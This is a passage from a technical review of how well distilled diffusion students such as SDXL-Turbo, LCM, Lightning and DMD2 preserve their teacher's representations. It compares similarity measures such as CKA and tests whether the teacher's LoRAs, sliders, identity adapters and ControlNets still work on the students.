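Multiplying by a rotation doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so every norm in the formula equals $\|X^\top X\|_F$ and CKA is exactly 1. But the student represents smiling along $(0,1)$, so adding the teacher's direction to the student's activations doesn't change the smile and instead reduces whatever the teacher's second coordinate represents. Cosine similarity does detect the rotation, because $(a,b)\cdot(-b,a)=0$ for every input.

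The second example has no rotation. The smile coordinate has a variance of 1 and is identical in both models. The other coordinate, perhaps contrast, has a variance of 100 and is unrelated between the models. If the two coordinates are also uncorrelated with each other, then for $n$ inputs

$$\tfrac1n X^\top X=\tfrac1n Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac1n Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

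$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1^2}{1^2+100^2}=\frac{1}{10{,}001}\approx 0.0001$$

The score is almost zero, yet $(1,0)$ still represents smiling in the student. Adding this vector will still produce a smile if the later layers use that coordinate as before. CKA weights each coordinate by the square of its variance, so contrast counts 10,000 times as much as the smile. If contrast were identical in the two models and their smile coordinates were unrelated, CKA would be 0.9999, even though the student had lost the smile direction.

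The table gives all the scores for these cases. The Procrustes score here is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$ divided by $\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F$. It equals 1 for a perfect fit. The cosines are averages for normally distributed coordinates.

| Student compared with teacher | Cosine | CKA | Procrustes | Regression | Does (1,0) still represent the smile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything rotated by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
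| Smile identical, contrast unrelated | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Contrast identical, smile unrelated | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

In every row, CKA, Procrustes and regression suggest the wrong answer about the direction. A better test is to project both models' activations onto $(1,0)$ and correlate the projections. If the teacher's two coordinates are uncorrelated, the correlations for the three rows are 0, 1 and 0. This test only shows whether the direction detects smiles in the student. Testing whether it causes them requires adding it to the student's activations and generating images.

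A 90-degree rotation is unlikely in a student that starts from its teacher's weights, because all the layers that produce or use the activations would have to change together, and nothing in the losses rewards that. A smaller rotation is more plausible. If the smile direction turned by 30 degrees, the teacher's vector would have a component along the new direction with 0.87 (cos 30°) of its length, and one at right angles with 0.5 of its length. If later layers responded linearly, the smile would be 13 percent weaker, and the component at right angles might also change something else in the image.

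Some training losses discourage rotation. *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss* uses a loss that includes the squared difference between corresponding feature maps in SDXL and its smaller student, so the loss increases if the student's feature maps are rotated relative to SDXL's. *Teachers Do More Than Teach* instead trains students to maximise a measure related to CKA, which allows the teacher and student to have different widths but doesn't penalise rotation. Students trained with either loss could have high CKA with their teachers, but we should expect the teacher's directions to work unchanged only in students trained with the first.

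### Problems with CKA in practice

Real activations often have a few coordinates that are much larger than the rest, as in the contrast example. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) measures CKA between language models block by block, then again after setting to zero the 1 percent of coordinates with the largest average size. For models from different families, the dip in similarity in the middle layers remained. For models from the same family, a different block became the least similar. A diffusion teacher and its student are also from the same family, so a claim about which of their blocks changed most should be checked in the same way.

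Too few inputs can also make CKA misleadingly high. For unrelated random activations of length $p$ on $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With a length of 1,280, that is 0.56 for 1,000 inputs and 0.013 for 100,000. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, which reduces the bias, and unbiased estimators are available. But if each image supplies only one row of the activation matrix, the matrix can easily have fewer rows than columns.

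Even an accurate similarity score needs a baseline. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared teacher image classifiers with both distilled students and an independently trained student of the same design. To test whether distilled students inherit the teacher's weaknesses, they altered images to fool the teacher. These images fooled the distilled students 48 to 52 percent of the time and the independent student 44.2 percent of the time, so distillation accounted for only 4 to 8 percentage points.

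Training an independent SDXL as a baseline would take a lot of compute. A baseline that needs no training is SDXL's similarity to itself at a nearby timestep. Suppose the CKA between SDXL and a student at timestep 999 is 0.9. If the CKA between SDXL's own activations at timesteps 999 and 900 is 0.99, distillation changed the activations more than this change in noise level does, and if it is 0.7, distillation changed them less.

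Raising CKA doesn't necessarily give a student the teacher's abilities. Wadhwa and colleagues paired attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter student with heads in an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had a similar effect on performance. They trained the student to remember which object was in which box. Training only to raise CKA between the paired heads moved accuracy from 0.72 to 0.73. Training the same heads on the teacher's answers gave 0.77, and combining the two losses gave 0.82. When the heads were paired at random, the combined loss gave only 0.63. Raising CKA helped when the paired heads had similar effects and the student also learned from the teacher's answers, so CKA can't replace a test of what a component does.

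### Same inputs or separate paths

A researcher can give both models the same noisy latent, timestep and prompt, or let each generate an image as it normally would. With the same inputs, any difference in the activations must come from the networks, so this is the right way to test whether they compute similar things. However, it may use latents that one of the models would never encounter in normal use.

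When each model follows its own sampling path, the comparison uses the activations it computes while generating images. This can help show whether the models use a feature in the same way, but it mixes differences between the networks with differences between their inputs. A small difference between their outputs at the first step gives them different latents at the second, and the paths can then move further apart. A one-step student also has no activations to compare with those from the remaining 49 steps of a 50-step teacher.

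Even starting both models from the same noise takes some care, because their latents can differ in size. SDXL at 1024 pixels starts from a 128 × 128 latent, while SDXL-Turbo at 512 pixels starts from a 64 × 64 one. *TWIST* (2026), which studies variety in the images of distilled models, averages each 2 × 2 block of SDXL's noise and multiplies the result by 2. The average of four independent values with variance 1 has a variance of 1/4, so doubling it restores the variance to 1. Turbo then starts from noise with the same coarse pattern as SDXL's.

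The models can't all use the same sampler either. *Inference-Time Diffusion Model Distillation* (2024) describes LCM and DMD2 as incompatible with conventional samplers. Both add new noise between steps, so a single run can differ from the teacher's by chance. A fair comparison would average over several runs.

Exchanging latents between the models can show whether their activations differ because of the latents or because of the networks. The researcher records the latents that SDXL and four-step DMD2 produce along their own paths, then runs both models on each set. If the activations differ when each model follows its own path but are similar when both models run on either set, the difference comes from the latents. If the activations differ even on the same latents, distillation has changed what the network computes.

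### What researchers have measured in diffusion models

There appears to be no published layer-by-layer comparison of SDXL's activations with those of Turbo, LCM, Lightning or DMD2 using CKA, cosine similarity or Procrustes alignment. The same seems true of SD-Turbo and its teacher, and of the distilled versions of PixArt and FLUX.1. The closest result for SDXL's hidden activations is indirect. Surkov and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on Turbo explained a high share of the variance in SDXL's activations.

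In *Distillation of Diffusion Features for Semantic Correspondence*, Fundel, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2024) directly compared how useful the features are for locating the same part of an object in two photographs. They added a little noise to each photograph, ran a model on it, and recorded the activations in one layer. For a marked point such as a cat's left ear, they chose the position in the other photograph whose activation had the highest cosine similarity. They counted a match as correct if its distance from the true point was at most a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object. The table gives the percentage of correct matches on three collections of photographs, with the same layer, prompt format and image size (768 pixels) throughout.

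| Model | Timestep | SPair-71k | PF-WILLOW | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 101 | 55.5 | 76.5 | 84.2 |
| SDXL-LCM | 64 | 54.5 | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 101 | 58.5 | 77.8 | 85.6 |

Turbo did better than SDXL on all three collections, and LCM did slightly worse than SDXL on two. At 1024 pixels, SDXL's usual size, Turbo still scored 59.5 on SPair-71k to SDXL's 57.9, though SDXL's timestep was 201 and Turbo's was 101. Turbo still had good information about the parts of objects after distillation.

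However, Fundel and colleagues matched each model's activations only with others from the same model. Rotating all of Turbo's activations would leave these scores unchanged, so the result doesn't show that Turbo and SDXL share directions. The latents at these timesteps also contain more image than noise, whereas a one-step student generates from pure noise. The models could therefore agree at low noise and differ at the noise level the student generates from. *ConceptAttention* (2025) also obtains useful features from a distilled model, using FLUX.1-schnell to mark out objects in images, but this doesn't measure how similar those features are to a teacher's.

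In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Skip-Tuning in Diffusion Sampling* (2024), Ma, Xue and colleagues compared EDM, a U-Net that generates 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures, with two one-step students distilled from it. They divided the norm of the activations from each skip connection by the norm of those already on the upsampling path. The average ratio was 0.446 in the teacher, 0.433 in a student trained with Diff-Instruct, and 0.404 in one trained with consistency distillation. The students' skip connections were therefore 3 and 9 percent weaker, relative to the upsampling path, than the teacher's. This fits the observation by Lin and colleagues that the upsampling path handles most of the generation in their one-step student.

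CKA could miss such a change entirely. If distillation shrank all the activations in a skip connection by 9 percent, CKA and cosine similarity would both still be 1. Yet the balance affects the output. When Ma and colleagues weakened the skip connections in the original EDM, by up to 45 percent at the bottom of the network, FID for a five-step sampler improved from 35.1 to 18.7. A comparison should therefore report the lengths of activations as well as their similarity.

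Ma and colleagues also measured how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. At the highest noise level, the gradient was 2.9 times as large in the consistency student as in the teacher. At a lower noise level, it was 9 times as large in the Diff-Instruct student. This makes sense, since a one-step student has to turn different noises into different finished pictures where the teacher produces only blurs. Adding a vector of the same length to hidden activations might also have a larger effect in a student, but they didn't test this, since they changed only the input.

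Attention maps would be easier to compare than activation vectors because their axes are image positions and prompt words, which both models share, so an arbitrary rotation isn't a concern. A researcher could check, for example, whether "smiling" receives attention at the mouth in both SDXL and Turbo, but no such comparison seems to have been published. SDXL may also be a poor model for this test. *Identity Decoupling for Multi-Subject Personalization of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports that SDXL's cross-attention maps are much less consistent than those of earlier Stable Diffusion models, and attributes this to the extra text information added to the timestep embedding. We would need to know how much SDXL's maps vary between noise samples before attributing a difference to distillation.

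The broadest comparison of teachers and students is based on their images. In *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, Mu (2026) tested 23 models, including SDXL and ten configurations of its students. Mu disturbed the encoded prompt, the latent entering the denoiser, or the prediction leaving it, either by shifting the values by a fixed amount, adding noise to them, or rescaling them. Mu then measured how much the images' statistics changed, and divided the change from shifting by the larger of the changes from noise and rescaling.

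Students responded similarly to their teachers when Mu disturbed the incoming latent. The ratios for SDXL and its students did not stay above 1 across the lower strengths. The ratios did stay above 1 for SD3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which predict a velocity instead of the noise, and for SD3.5-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. At the weakest disturbance, the ratio was 13.0 for SD3.5 and 8.9 for SD3.5-Turbo. Students differed more from one another when Mu disturbed the outgoing prediction. For Hyper-SD, another student of SDXL, the ratio rose from 0.35 with one step to 0.72 with eight, so the number of steps mattered about as much as the training method.

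These ratios describe the whole generation process, and models with quite different activations could have the same ratio. Mu disturbed the latent or the prediction at every step, 50 times in SDXL but only one to eight times in its students. SDXL also ran at 512 pixels, half its usual width. The shared response to the latent is therefore evidence that distillation preserves a general property of the teacher, but we can infer little from it about particular features.

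### GPT-2 and its half-depth student

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared two language models layer by layer. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and its student DistilGPT-2 has six, initialized from every other layer of GPT-2. They measured similarity on 1,000 short stories with an unbiased version of CKA. When they matched layers by relative depth, CKA was 0.9998 in the early layers, 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 in the late ones. When they matched layers by index, which pairs the student's last layer with a middle layer of GPT-2, the late score was 0.314.

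In the late layers matched by depth, cosine similarity was still 0.969, but CKA was 0.790. A large offset shared by the activations for all the texts would produce this pattern.

Similar attention patterns didn't guarantee the same function either. GPT-2 has late attention heads that help it complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. The attention patterns of the closest heads in DistilGPT-2 correlated with GPT-2's by as much as 0.78, but none of these heads favoured the right name. DistilGPT-2 favoured the right name in 35.2 percent of cases, compared with 94.8 percent for GPT-2. On a task about which year comes later, a DistilGPT-2 head correlated at 0.945 with its GPT-2 counterpart, and DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7 percent of GPT-2's performance.

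These numbers are a weak guide to how similar SDXL's students are to SDXL. SDXL-Turbo could be more similar to its teacher than DistilGPT-2 is, because it keeps every block and starts from all of SDXL's weights, while DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2. But Turbo could also be less similar, especially at high noise, because it has to do in one pass what SDXL does in fifty steps, while DistilGPT-2 has the same task as GPT-2, predicting the next token in one pass.

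## Running the teacher's adapters on the student

It is easy to test directly whether an adapter trained on SDXL will work on one of its students, and no similarity score can show this. The four SDXL students (DMD2, LCM, Turbo and Lightning) keep SDXL's layers, so a LoRA trained on SDXL fits their weight matrices without conversion. Gandikota and Bau added the same adapters to SDXL and all four students and measured how much the images changed.

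### Sliders, styles and SliderSpace directions

Gandikota and Bau trained Concept Sliders for age, smiling and muscularity. They also trained customization adapters, which teach a model a subject or style from a few example images, for Lego, watercolour and crayon. For these they used Custom Diffusion, which changes only the cross-attention layers, and DreamBooth, which ties the new subject to a unique identifier in the prompt. According to an earlier version of the paper, they trained the sliders and customization adapters as LoRAs. The remaining adapters came from SliderSpace, which takes one prompt and breaks down the differences among images from different starting noises into numbered directions. A direction might control texture, lighting or layout. They tested directions 1, 16 and 32 for the prompt "car".

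The measure is based on the CLIP score, which compares the vectors that a network called CLIP computes for an image and a text. Gandikota and Bau report the percentage change:

$$\text{effect} = 100 \times \frac{\text{CLIP}_{\text{edited}} - \text{CLIP}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CLIP}_{\text{original}}}$$

The paper doesn't specify the text, but for a slider it is presumably a description of the attribute, such as "smiling person". The text used for the SliderSpace directions is less clear, because they have no names. In the same paper, SDXL's ordinary images score 31.8 against their own prompts. An effect of 30 percent would raise an image's score from 24.5 to 31.8, which is a large change.

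An adapter's functional recovery is its effect on the student divided by its effect on SDXL. The smile slider had an effect of 19.7 percent on SDXL and 33.5 percent on Turbo, so its functional recovery on Turbo was 1.70. The table gives each adapter's effect on SDXL in percent and its functional recovery on each student, calculated from the published effects.

| Adapter | Effect on SDXL | DMD2 | LCM | Turbo | Lightning |
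|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age slider | 20.4 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Smile slider | 19.7 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Muscular slider | 34.6 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Lego | 32.2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Watercolour style | 34.3 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Crayon style | 32.7 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| SliderSpace direction 1 | 29.3 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SliderSpace direction 16 | 32.9 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
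| SliderSpace direction 32 | 30.7 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Ratio of average effects | 29.6 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Every adapter moved every student's images in the intended direction. The average effect was 29.6 percent on SDXL, 26.8 on DMD2, 27.5 on LCM, 29.5 on Turbo and 28.6 on Lightning. Of the 36 functional recoveries, 29 lie between 0.8 and 1.2. These results suggest that SDXL sliders can be used in these faster models.

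Most adapters lost a little of their effect, since 28 of the 36 values are below 1. Turbo's average recovery is 0.99 mainly because of the smile slider, and it drops to 0.94 without that row. SliderSpace direction 1 kept only 76 percent of its effect on Lightning, although Gandikota and Bau write that the SliderSpace directions transfer "perfectly". The table has no error ranges, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

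The results only partly support Lin and colleagues' argument that Lightning should be more compatible with existing LoRAs than students that jump to a clean image at every step. Lightning had the highest average recovery on the three customization adapters, at 1.02, compared with 0.88 for Turbo, 0.87 for DMD2 and 0.81 for LCM. But Turbo and LCM beat it on the Concept Sliders, and it came last on the SliderSpace directions.

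### Does a working adapter mean a preserved representation?

Gandikota and Bau conclude from these results that distillation preserved the students' representations of concepts. The table is strong evidence that the adapters have the same kind of effect on both models, but weaker evidence that the representations were preserved.

One reason is that an adapter can keep most of its effect even when the student's directions have changed a fair amount. If the student's smile direction had rotated 25 degrees from the teacher's, a LoRA that pushed along the teacher's direction would keep 91 percent of its effect, by the same calculation as for the 30-degree rotation earlier. DMD2's average recovery of 0.90 is therefore equally consistent with a rotation of about that size and with no rotation but a slightly weaker response.

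Some adapters also depend very little on the student's hidden activations. In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the text encoders, and distillation changes the U-Net but not those encoders. A LoRA on a key or value matrix therefore receives the same input in Turbo as in SDXL. Its success shows that the student's later layers still respond to what the LoRA adds, but not that the student's image activations resemble the teacher's. This applies especially to Custom Diffusion, which trains only cross-attention layers. A LoRA on a layer that processes image activations would be a harder test, but Gandikota and Bau don't report results by layer.

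The CLIP change also does not measure side effects, such as a new pose or background, which makes both high and low values harder to interpret. A recovery of 1.70 could mean that Turbo produces a clearer smile, or that the slider is too strong for Turbo and has begun to distort the face. Measuring the change outside the mouth, as Xu and colleagues do for their interventions, would help distinguish these cases.

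Dividing by the original score also lowers the measured effect for a student whose unedited images already score higher. Suppose SDXL's unedited portraits score 20 for "smiling person" and a student's score 22 because it already tends to produce smiles. If the slider raises both to 24, the effect is 20 percent on SDXL and 9 percent on the student. The functional recovery is then only 0.45, even though the edited images match the text equally well. Publishing the scores before and after each edit would remove the ambiguity.

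Guidance also differs between the models, and it can amplify an adapter's effect in SDXL but not in Turbo. Gandikota and Bau acknowledge that absolute scores vary with the guidance scale, but note that the changes are positive in every case. This reasonably supports the claim that the adapters work, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect survives, because a student could respond more weakly or more strongly to the LoRA in each pass and still end up with a similar CLIP change.

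Guidance is also unlikely to explain all the variation in the table. If each student scaled every adapter by the same factor, its recoveries would be similar across adapters. But Lightning has 0.71 for smiling and 1.22 for age, though both are face sliders, and Turbo has 1.70 for smiling and 0.93 for age. Either the measurements are noisy or distillation changes the response to some attributes more than others. Repeating the test with several independently trained smile sliders would show which.

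Two controls are missing. The first is a random LoRA with weights of the same size. It would show how large a difference could arise by chance, but it is unlikely to overturn the main result, because a random change would probably not raise the score for a particular attribute by 20 or 30 percent. The second is a network with SDXL's architecture and independently trained weights. If SDXL's sliders failed on that network, we could attribute their success on the students to the weights the students inherited.

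An even more useful control would be the one suggested earlier for similarity scores, a copy of SDXL trained further without distillation, because adapters often still work after ordinary fine-tuning. *T2I-Adapter* (2023) describes adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that also control version 1.5 and custom models, as long as they all come from the same original model. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) also reuses its adapters on two community models, Comic Diffusion and Protogen.

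### Training an adapter on the student

Gandikota and Bau also trained adapters on the students and ran them on SDXL. Their supplementary material shows pictures of a golden dragon, a mythical warrior and a cute cartoon style, made with adapters from Turbo, DMD2 and Lightning. The adapters clearly affect SDXL's output, but the paper gives no scores for this direction of transfer, so we can't calculate functional recovery or tell whether it works as well as transfer from SDXL to the students.

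LCM is absent from these pictures because the researchers had trouble training LoRAs on it, which they attribute to its specialised architecture and training procedure. SDXL's adapters still transferred well to LCM, with an average recovery of 0.93, so a student can evidently respond well to adapters trained on another model even when it is hard to train them on the student itself.

*D-OPSD* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason, based on two newer few-step models, Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2-klein. Ordinary fine-tuning uses noisy versions of real images, whereas a few-step student normally receives latents that it has partly generated itself. The training therefore changes the student's behaviour on inputs it would never encounter when generating images, and can damage its ability to generate in a few steps. The same mismatch may have affected LCM, but Gandikota and Bau did not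 investigate the cause. Their success with the other three students shows that the mismatch doesn't always prevent training.

The usual diffusion loss is also unsuitable for training an adapter on a one-step student, because at pure noise the loss is lowest for a blurry image, and the student has no later steps to sharpen it. Training the adapter on the teacher and moving it to the student is therefore often easier.

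Jiang and colleagues also tested that approach. They trained LoRAs on the many-step versions of their two models, using only a few images (four, for example) of each subject or style, then added the LoRAs to the few-step versions. They compared the outputs with the target images by DINO distance, which uses features from an image-recognition network (lower is better). A vision-language model also rated how consistent the subject or style was, and a reward model scored image quality. The results for Z-Image-Turbo were as follows.

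| Adapter on Z-Image-Turbo | DINO distance | Consistency rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 1.00 | 3.51 |
| LoRA from the many-step model | 0.159 | 1.85 | 3.61 |
| Trained on Z-Image-Turbo, ordinary loss | 0.221 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| Trained on Z-Image-Turbo, DreamBooth | 0.090 | 3.06 | 2.56 |
| Trained on Z-Image-Turbo, D-OPSD | 0.082 | 3.33 | 3.80 |

The paper's own method, D-OPSD, trains the model on latents from the model's own generation process. The LoRA transferred from the many-step model preserved image quality, but it reduced the distance to the target only half as much as D-OPSD did. On FLUX.2-klein, the transferred LoRA again reduced the distance about half as much, and the consistency rating stayed at 1.00, the same as with no adapter.

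These results are less encouraging than those for SDXL's sliders, perhaps because a particular toy or dog is harder to reproduce than a crayon style. A CLIP score could rise as soon as an image looks like a crayon drawing, whereas these tests require the right individual object. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well the LoRAs worked on the many-step models, so we can't tell how much of their effect carried over to the students. The training recipe could also be responsible. On Z-Image-Turbo itself, training with DreamBooth got much closer to the target than training with the ordinary loss, so a DreamBooth LoRA trained on the many-step model might also have transferred better.

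### Adapters that supply a face

Some adapters bring in information from outside the model. For example, a user can supply a photograph of a face and ask for an image of the same person on a beach. The student only has to respond correctly to the signals that the adapter adds, so it doesn't need to store the person's identity.

Zheng (2026), in *When Few Steps Are Enough*, moved InfuseNet, an identity adapter trained with FLUX.1-dev, to FLUX.1-schnell. InfuseNet starts from a vector $e_{\text{id}}$ that a face-recognition network, ArcFace, computes from the photograph. In Zheng's description, it then adds a term to the activations $h_\ell$ of each transformer block $\ell$:

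$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\text{InfuseNet}_\ell(e_{\text{id}})$$

The added term in this formula depends on the face, not on $h_\ell$, so moving the adapter is like moving a set of steering vectors, one for each block. Zheng left the adapter's weights and strength unchanged, replaced dev with schnell, cut the steps from 28 to 4 and set guidance to zero.

Zheng tested 28 faces with three prompts each and used ArcFace to compare the generated faces with the originals. Average similarity rose from 0.587 on dev to 0.615 on schnell, with increases for all three prompts, and generation time fell from 10.3 seconds to 1.7. The adapter therefore worked at least as well on schnell as on dev, the model it was trained with, though schnell may be a sibling of dev rather than its student.

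Much of the improvement may come from stopping early. When Zheng stopped dev after 4 steps, the similarity was 0.609. That test used only portraits of 10 faces, so it is best compared with the portrait results from the main test, where dev scored 0.575 after 28 steps and schnell scored 0.608. Dev at 4 steps therefore matched schnell almost exactly, although the two tests used different sets of faces. Zheng suggests that the model forms the face in the first few steps and then mainly refines texture, lighting and contrast, which can slightly weaken the likeness.

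Early stopping doesn't help with every prompt, however. When Zheng asked for an anime illustration, dev's likeness score was lower after 4 steps (0.505) than after 8 (0.615) or 28 (0.589). To isolate the effect of distillation, we would need results for dev and schnell at 4 steps with the same faces and prompts.

The anime test includes a control that the SDXL experiment lacks. Zheng reduced the adapter to a quarter of its strength, and similarity stayed below 0.09 at every step count tested. Nearly all the likeness at full strength therefore came from the adapter rather than from faces that happened to look similar. Zheng ran this control only on dev.

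An identity adapter for SDXL gave more uneven results. *IP-Adapter* (2023) introduced a way to use an image as a prompt through a second cross-attention calculation, whose output is added to that of the text:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image the model is generating, while $K'$ and $V'$ come from the reference image. Unlike the InfuseNet term in Zheng's formula, this addition depends on the model's own activations, which determine $Q$. If distillation changed those activations, the adapter could place the features of the reference face in the wrong part of the image.

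*FastFace* (Karpukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) tested a face version of this adapter on four SDXL students, using 54 faces and 120 prompts. Each student took four steps. The table gives the average face similarity and the number of images in which a detector found no face.

| Student | Face similarity | Images with no face found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-SD | 0.567 | 2 |
| LCM | 0.515 | 53 |
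| Lightning | 0.504 | 4 |
| Turbo | 0.336 | 161 |

Turbo did much worse than the others, though it had the highest average recovery in the experiment with sliders and styles. A good result with one kind of adapter doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Turbo generates images at half SDXL's width and height, which may make faces harder to reproduce or recognise. Karpukhin and colleagues don't give a score for the many-step SDXL, so we can compare the students with each other but can't say how much any of them lost.

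Two changes, used together, raised similarity for all four students without training. The first raised the adapter's attention weights $A$ to a power and multiplied them by a constant, $A \to sA^p$, which concentrated attention on the face. The second was a form of guidance that treats the text and the face separately. Turbo's similarity rose from 0.336 to 0.416, and the other students gained between 0.010 and 0.039. At least part of Turbo's low score therefore came from how the adapter was applied rather than from an inability to use the information. The same changes might also have improved SDXL.

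### Edges, depth and other spatial controls

ControlNet is an adapter that guides image generation with a map of the desired image, such as outlines, a depth map or a human pose. A separate network processes the map and adds its outputs to the activations of the frozen U-Net. Because the map specifies where everything should be, researchers can measure how closely the generated image follows it. They have found that control over broad layout usually transfers from teacher to student, but control over fine detail often does not.

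*CCM* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to test this. It took ControlNets trained on a diffusion model and ran them unchanged on a consistency model, the same type of student as LCM, using four steps. The student followed the general content of the control maps, but many images looked unrealistic, especially those based on sketches. When the student filled in a masked part of an image, the rest of the image changed too. The evidence consists of pictures, so it doesn't show how often these faults occurred.

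In *Noise Consistency Training*, Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) made a one-step student from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran the teacher's ControlNets on it. They made the student with Diff-Instruct, a distillation method that matches distributions, as DMD2 does. They measured error by extracting a new map from each generated image and taking its average absolute difference from the map they had supplied. The last column is for a ControlNet they trained specifically for the student.

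| Control | Teacher, 50 steps | Student, teacher's ControlNet | Increase in error | Student, its own ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map | 0.093 | 0.097 | 4% | 0.088 |
| Soft outlines (HED) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 12% | 0.060 |
| Thin edges (Canny) | 0.113 | 0.141 | 25% | 0.110 |
| Image at one-eighth resolution | 0.065 | 0.126 | 94% | 0.053 |

The depth ControlNet transferred almost without loss. The error was larger for outlines and larger still for thin edges, which have to match more exactly. It nearly doubled when the task was to enlarge a small image, where the student must reproduce colours and textures as well as shapes. This is the clearest evidence that coarse control transfers better than fine control, though it comes from one student and four kinds of map.

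Image quality also fell. The average FID rose from 15.2 for the teacher to 22.2 for the student with the teacher's ControlNets. FID was calculated against the teacher's own uncontrolled images, so some of this increase could simply reflect differences between the student and the teacher. But the student reached 14.3 with its own ControlNets, which suggests that most of the increase came from the mismatch between the student and the teacher's ControlNets.

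Fine control is probably lost because the teacher settles layout and detail at different noise levels. Lin and colleagues observed this when they used part of SDXL as a discriminator. It responded to fine detail but not to the image's structure at low timesteps, and to structure at high timesteps. A ControlNet trained on such a model may likewise correct layout at high noise levels and thin edges at low ones, late in generation. A one-step student runs only once, at the highest noise level, so it would receive mostly layout corrections.

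If this explanation is right, students that take more steps should have fewer problems. Lin and colleagues' pictures are consistent with this, since Lightning followed both depth maps and thin edges, and image quality fell with fewer steps. However, Xiao and colleagues still saw faults with four steps, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. A direct test would run one ControlNet on the one-, two-, four- and eight-step versions of Lightning and measure the error for each kind of map.

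A ControlNet can be trained on a one-step student, but it needs a suitable loss. In *Adding Additional Control to One-Step Diffusion with Joint Distribution Matching*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the ordinary denoising loss made the student follow the control but produce blurry images. With a standard distillation loss, the images were sharp but ignored the control. Their method avoids both problems by using separate loss terms for matching the control and producing realistic images.

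A teacher's adapter can fail on the student even when the student can still follow the control. In the test with small images, the teacher's ControlNet had an error of 0.126 on the student, while a ControlNet retrained for the student had an error of 0.053. The student's weights were the same in both cases, so distillation had not removed its ability to follow the control precisely.

Xiao and colleagues trained one lightweight adapter that helped a consistency model use ControlNets for sketches, thin edges, masks, poses and low-resolution images. It also improved results for depth maps and soft outlines, which they had left out of its training. This suggests that the ControlNets fail on the student partly for a shared reason that a single correction can address, rather than only because distillation damaged the response to each kind of control separately.

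## When the distillation update and an adapter combine, and when they conflict

Distillation and LoRA training both change a model's weight matrices, so loading the teacher's LoRA into a student adds one change to the other. If $W$ is one of the teacher's matrices, $D$ is the weight drift and $\Delta = \alpha BA$ is the adapter, the student computes with

$$W + D + \Delta$$

The adapter update $\Delta$ was trained on a network without the distillation update $D$. A short calculation gives the conditions under which the adapter should keep its effect when $D$ is added.

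### When an adapter should keep its effect

Let $f(W;x)$ be the denoiser's prediction for an input $x$, meaning a latent, a timestep and a prompt. If the adapter is small, its effect on the teacher is roughly proportional to $\Delta$:

$$f(W+\Delta;x)-f(W;x)\;\approx\;J_W(x)[\Delta]$$

Here $J_W(x)$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights, which we can call the model's local response. The student has different weights and may receive different inputs $x'$, so the effect there is

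$$f(W+D+\Delta;x')-f(W+D;x')\;\approx\;J_{W+D}(x')[\Delta]$$

The two effects are close if the drift hardly changes the local response and the student's inputs resemble the teacher's.

For identical inputs and a smooth network, the difference between the two effects has an exact form. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, derive it for a closely related comparison, and the same steps give

$$\text{effect on student}-\text{effect on teacher}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2 f(W+sD+u\Delta;x)[D,\Delta]\;ds\,du$$

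The second derivative $\nabla^2 f$ measures how much moving the weights along $D$ alters the effect of a change along $\Delta$. Suppose a network has one weight, with $f(w)=w^2$, $w=1$, drift $D=0.1$ and adapter $\Delta=0.2$. The adapter adds $1.2^2-1^2=0.44$ to the teacher's output and $1.3^2-1.1^2=0.48$ to the student's. The difference, 0.04, is the second derivative (2) times the drift times the adapter.

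For a single linear layer the difference is zero, because $(W+D+\Delta)x-(W+D)x=\Delta x$ whatever $D$ is. Drift in a matrix therefore doesn't change what an adapter on that matrix adds to the layer's output for a given input. The adapter can fail only because the layer's inputs have changed or because later layers respond differently.

The approximation gets worse as the adapter or the drift grows. It also covers only one call to the denoiser, whereas over several steps the adapter changes the latents that later calls receive. Nor does it account for image quality, since an adapter could have its full effect on the style while impairing the student's ability to produce a sharp picture in a few calls.

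### Distillation as an adapter

In *LCM-LoRA*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023) learned the distillation update as a LoRA. They used LCM's consistency loss, but froze the teacher's weights and trained only low-rank matrices. For SDXL, these matrices contain 197 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in the whole model by their count. Loading the LoRA into SDXL produces a student that needs about four sampling steps.

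They then added it to LoRAs that other people had trained on particular painting styles:

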